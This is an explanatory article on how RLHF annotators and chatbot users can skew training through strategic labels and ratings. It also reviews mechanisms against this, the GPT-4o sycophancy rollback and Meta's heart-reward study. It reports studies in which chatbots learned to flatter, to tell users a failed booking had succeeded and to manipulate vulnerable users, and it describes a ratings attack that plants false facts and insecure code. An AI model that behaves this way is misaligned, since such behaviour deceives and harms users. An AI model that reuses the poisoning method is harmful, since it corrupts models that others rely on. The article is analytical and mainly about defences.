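Suppose five annotators' weights on kettle mentions are −2, −1, −1, 1 and 1. The average is −0.4 and the median is −1, so either would make the model avoid the kettle. If the last annotator claims a weight of 9, the average rises to 1.2 and the model promotes the kettle, but the median stays at −1.

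The fourth step is pessimistic. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.5, the median must lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so the model still avoids the kettle. If each could be wrong by 1.5, the median might be as high as 0.5. The method then makes the model neutral about the kettle, because training it to favor or avoid the kettle might be a mistake.

This caution leaves a small incentive to lie, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. An annotator with a weak preference may want to exaggerate it so that estimation errors don't obscure its direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee about the model's quality, since no annotator has a reason to reverse a preference.

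### The assumption behind it

The pessimistic median avoids the 1/k bound only under the extra assumption that the developer can set each feature independently of the others. This means that the combinations of average features that models can achieve form a box, or hyperrectangle. The developer then decides separately for each feature whether the model should have more or less of it. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options, and the median works in the same way.

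The assumption also rules out the emoticon attack, which worked because the only model that mentioned the kettle also used emoticons. Real features are often connected like this, so the guarantees may not hold for an ordinary chatbot. For example, no answer can be both as short and as complete as possible.

### What the guarantees are worth

If the assumption holds, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs each annotator labels, so labelling four times as many pairs halves it. The pairs must also cover the whole range of possible models, including those that only a lie would produce.

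A second guarantee concerns quality. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage of the data, the model's average value falls short of the best possible by at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing, which means eight times as many labels in total. The paper doesn't give values for the constants and has no experiments, so a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

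The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of annotators grows. This happens if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. If 60% of people have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 4, the average is 1 and the median is −1. Hiring more annotators won't close that gap, and using the median will keep favoring the majority's mild preference over the minority's much stronger one.

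### Charging for influence

Another approach is to let people exaggerate but charge them for the effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups that share one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. They adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, under which each group pays

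what the other groups would have gained without it − what they gain with it

Suppose three departments must choose between models A and B. A is worth $5,000 to the first department, while B is worth $3,000 to the second and $4,000 to the third. B wins by $7,000 to $5,000. Without the second department, A would have won and the other two would have gained $5,000 instead of $4,000, so the second department pays the $1,000 difference. By the same reasoning, the third pays $2,000 and the first pays nothing. The first department could get A by claiming it was worth $8,000, but it would owe $7,000 for a model worth $5,000 to it.

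Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its own size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group. Once the charges applied, reporting honestly gave the best result in every case tested.

Calculating the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, because the developer has to find out what model the other groups would have had without that group. Reusing versions of the model saved during the main run avoids the extra runs but loses the strict guarantee.

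The scheme charges participants, so it suits customers who share a model better than hired annotators, who are unlikely to agree to pay to label data. Peer prediction pays annotators instead, but a few cents per label won't stop someone with $10,000 at stake in the result from misreporting. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models the two problems together, with annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth.

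### Giving accurate people more weight

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use influence as the reward. In their main example, drivers tell a navigation service how likely it is that a road is congested, and road sensors later show whether it was. The service then multiplies each driver's weight by

1 − α × (report − outcome)²

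where the outcome is 1 for congestion and 0 for a clear road, and α is a small positive number. A driver who thinks the chance of congestion is 60% loses an average of 0.24α by reporting 0.6, 0.28α by reporting 0.8 and 0.40α by reporting 1. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight.

A simpler rule can reward lying. Suppose a report within 0.2 of the outcome earns a weight of 1, one within 0.5 earns half that, and anything else earns nothing. The same driver can expect a weight of 0.3 for honestly reporting 0.6, but a weight of 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

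Hao and Duan's method gradually shifts influence to the most accurate drivers. They show that the median can't do this, because it gives no extra influence to a driver who is always right.

The method needs a correct answer that becomes known later, and no sensor can show which poem is better or how strongly a chatbot should favour one brand of kettle. Hao and Duan also assume that workers want influence or pay for its own sake. Someone promoting a product could build up weight by answering checkable questions accurately, then use that weight on a question nobody can check.

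### Do real annotators do this?

None of these papers documents a real annotator who misreported preferences to steer a language model. Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk lied in screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned, but those workers wanted access to better-paid tasks. The contractor who admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose comes closer, but there is no sign that they wanted to do more than spoil the data.

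The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that steering doesn't happen. Developers rarely publish labels with information about who gave them. Even if they did, an annotator who always favoured one brand would look much like someone who sincerely preferred it.

Hired annotators usually don't know how the developer will combine their labels, and some don't know whose model they are training. That makes the emoticon attack implausible, because it requires knowing the other annotators' weights and the available models. Plain exaggeration doesn't require that knowledge. An annotator who wants the model to mention kettles more often can pick the answer with the kettle every time.

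A bigger obstacle is that one person supplies only a small share of the labels in a large project. If 10,000 annotators do equal amounts of work, each supplies 0.01% of the labels, and somebody who controls 40 accounts supplies 0.4%. The share could be much larger on a narrow subject. If 20 specialists divide all the medical answers equally, each supplies 5% of those labels. Halpern and colleagues say many developers also collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. A lone liar then changes the result only when the other annotators are almost evenly split.

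Developers also select annotators who share their views. When OpenAI hired people to label answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its criteria included a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The cut-off would screen out some people with unusual aims, but not someone who answered the test honestly and started lying afterwards.

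Many annotators may not have firm preferences to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked to label an answer. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. People who answer this way are unlikely to be trying to steer a model. But if honest labels are this unstable, a few annotators who always push in the same direction could decide many close cases.

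Strategic reporting seems much more likely among groups that share a model, as in Sun and colleagues' example. If five hospitals commission a model together, each supplies a fifth of the preferences, knows roughly what the others want and has to use the model every day.

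## Thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users

Developers also collect free ratings from users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that most chatbots put under each answer. Users asked the questions themselves, so they often know better than a paid annotator whether an answer helped. But they haven't passed any test or signed a contract, and they can ask the chatbot whatever they like before rating its reply.

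### What the companies say about ratings

OpenAI trains its models on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the entire conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may also train on conversations that users rate. It keeps them for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using them. By default, it doesn't train on business customers' conversations, except those that users rate. A firm's administrators can switch off the rating buttons.

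According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when users who have turned off activity saving rate an answer, they also send Google up to 24 hours of their chats. Trained staff review this feedback, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technology.

These policies cover what the companies may do with a rating, but not how many ratings they train on or how much weight each one gets.

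### How a heart becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta trained on ratings from users of its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which ones would get a heart. Hearts are too rare to learn from easily, so the team raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%, which also increases the influence of any false hearts.

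The team then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on the reward for predicted hearts. All three got the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from models trained on annotators' labels. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
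|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The two versions trained on hearts therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The reward model also tended to give low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because users rarely reward a refusal.

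### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the clicks had probably made matters worse, because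 users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the clicks contributed.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response.

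OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people use the chatbot. The same kind of click therefore helped to train the update and to justify releasing it. If users reward flattery, it shows up as an improvement in these trials.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

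This did not require anyone to cheat. As far as anyone knows, users rated sincerely, and those who enjoyed a compliment were entitled to give it a thumbs-up.

### What the provider gains from approval

A shop that tolerates fake reviews eventually disappoints its customers, but a chatbot company's interests are less clear, because answers that please people may also bring them back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to users returning. New users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of their first-day answers with hearts, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. These are correlations, and people who like a product tend both to praise it and to return. The team also suggests trying retention as a reward, along with trust.

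Users may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them, and counting return visits doesn't distinguish the two. The provider is often the only party with enough data to study the difference, and it benefits either way, at least for a while. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which suggests that very obvious flattery is bad for business. A milder version might have raised the same measures without causing complaints.

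### Flattery aimed at a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In each round, they trained the model to produce more conversations like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs again, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

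When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. In one test, a chef admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

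An invented example shows why a company could miss this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of good advice but only 30% of vulnerable users do, while 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful advice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice has an average approval rate of 79.0%. If it gives the vulnerable users harmful advice instead, the rate rises to 80.2%, which the company would see as a small improvement.

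Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

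The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part. The notes about users' characters also made vulnerable users fairly easy to identify, although similar behaviour appeared with subtler clues when half of the users were vulnerable. The study shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This hints at a link, but these platforms also offer AI companions, which may attract more vulnerable people.

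### How much people prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only weak support for the simple explanation of sycophancy, that people like being agreed with and models learn this from their ratings. They examined three sets of human choices between chatbot answers, using an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user. In the Chatbot Arena data, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

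Much of this preference was also reasonable, since it was often strongest when the user was right and a chatbot should agree. The main exception was in the Arena data, where the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral claims, such as a bad excuse for their own behaviour. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

This is good evidence that people don't generally prefer flattery, but thumbs-up ratings could still reward it. All three datasets contain choices between answers, and flattery is easier to notice beside a franker answer. Arena's voters are also the most like ordinary chatbot users, since they ask their own questions and choose what they like. Training can also magnify a weak preference, as it did with jargon in the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied.

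Sycophancy may also arise after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. That fits OpenAI's remark that ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. The researchers work at Meta, which has an interest in showing that user preferences are safe to train on. However, they report the Arena exception clearly.

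### Planting a false fact with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT that has since been revised, shows how a user can plant information in a model through ratings, even though the user chooses only the request and the rating, while the model writes the answer. The attacker words a request so that the model produces a false statement about half of the time and a true one otherwise, then approves the false statements and rejects the true ones. The attacker could not approve a false statement that never appeared, and approving one that always appeared would teach the model little.

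The researchers tested this mainly on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. They simulated the ratings with 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public set of ordinary feedback. First they assumed the attacker could write directly into the training data. The trained model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

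An attacker limited to requests and ratings did less well. Each multiple-choice question had two options, one true or safe and the other planted.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about things that don't exist | 5% | 51% to 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | No lasting effect |
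| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

General ability again stayed about the same, so a company that checked only general test scores would have noticed nothing.

The attack had less effect than the multiple-choice results suggest. Random guessing would pick the planted option half the time, so a rise from 5% to 51% means the model lost its preference for the truth without gaining one for the falsehood. People also rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented things or the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers, even in tests where the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were false, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time.

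The insecure code is more troubling because it appeared in 60% of solutions to ordinary programming tasks. It skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this behavior was easier to train because the model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it do so routinely.

Diluting the false ratings with honest ones did not stop the attack. When the attacker supplied 100 ratings and ordinary users 10,000, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, much as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. But the honest ratings were about other subjects. If many real users had rated answers to the same financial question, their ratings might have corrected the model.

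The method's success also seems to depend on how the developer trains the model. With DPO, another common training method, the paper reports only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, which seems overstated.

All of these results come from small models, and in most of the tests the attacker supplied at least a tenth of the ratings. GPT-5, a much stronger model, produced the planted statement 43% of the time when the researchers asked in the right way, but they did not then train it on the ratings. The researchers could not test the safeguards of any deployed chatbot, though they contacted the major providers about the problem.

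### Account limits, filters and trusted raters

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings one account can contribute. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, people must sign in to rate an answer, which makes such a limit possible. On its own, the limit would be as cheap to evade as a limit on votes per account on Arena, because an attacker can buy more accounts. A company that removes user IDs before using the ratings, as Anthropic does, would have to apply the limit before it removes the IDs.

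Unreliable raters are harder to filter out among chatbot users than among paid annotators, because the company can't insert test questions into users' private conversations. Cai and Li propose occasionally showing users two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random choose each equally often. In one simulation, dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%. This method would catch careless users, but an attacker who judged most answers honestly and lied only about one product would still appear reliable.

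A company could instead filter ratings based on the user's request. In the method Hillel and colleagues used, the false statement first appears in the user's message, so the company could ignore approval of any answer that merely repeats what the user supplied. That would also discard some honest ratings, such as those from people who asked for spelling corrections, and nobody has tested whether attackers could get around it. Han and colleagues tried removing harmful examples from their heart data but saw little improvement. They kept the hostile examples and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them. A safety reward might block dangerous advice, but there is no obvious reason it would penalise a polite falsehood about a kettle.

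Waiting before training on ratings would give a company time to notice that dozens of new accounts all praised the same claim. Some companies are shortening that wait instead. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. The speed helps because reactions are most useful for training the version that produced the answers. Cursor tests each version before releasing it, but the attack in "LLM Hypnosis" left general test scores almost unchanged. If a company discovers false ratings only after training on them, it has to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

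Waiting can also produce a better signal. In its user trials, Cursor measures whether the model's code is still in the project later, which is harder to fake than a click because someone has to keep the bad code. For a chatbot that gives advice, a rating a week later might be more informative than one given while the user is still feeling flattered.

Companies can also compare users' ratings with those of paid annotators they trust. In Meta's experiment, hearts rose by 28% while the helpfulness score, based on annotators' judgments, fell by 16%. A disagreement like this should stop a release. Annotators also make mistakes, but probably not the same ones as users who want encouragement. They are less likely to catch a planted fact, because they would have to happen to ask about it. A company could ask them to check subjects on which ratings had suddenly increased.

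These defences would work better together, since an attacker would then need many accounts, varied requests and some patience. None of the studies tests such a combination against someone trying to beat it.

### No known commercial case

There is no documented case of a company buying thumbs-up ratings to make a deployed chatbot favour its products. Han and colleagues mention that feedback from Meta's users is occasionally adversarial, but they don't say who was responsible or whether money was involved. Outsiders can't inspect the ratings, so the provider might be the only one to notice such a campaign.

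Still, buying ratings would be a strange choice for an advertiser in 2026. Planted web posts are cheap and can reach a chatbot's answers within hours, as the Fudan researchers found. False ratings would have to get through the company's filters, could take effect only in a new version of the model, and might change nothing. The buyer also couldn't check that the seller had delivered, because ratings, unlike GitHub stars, aren't public.
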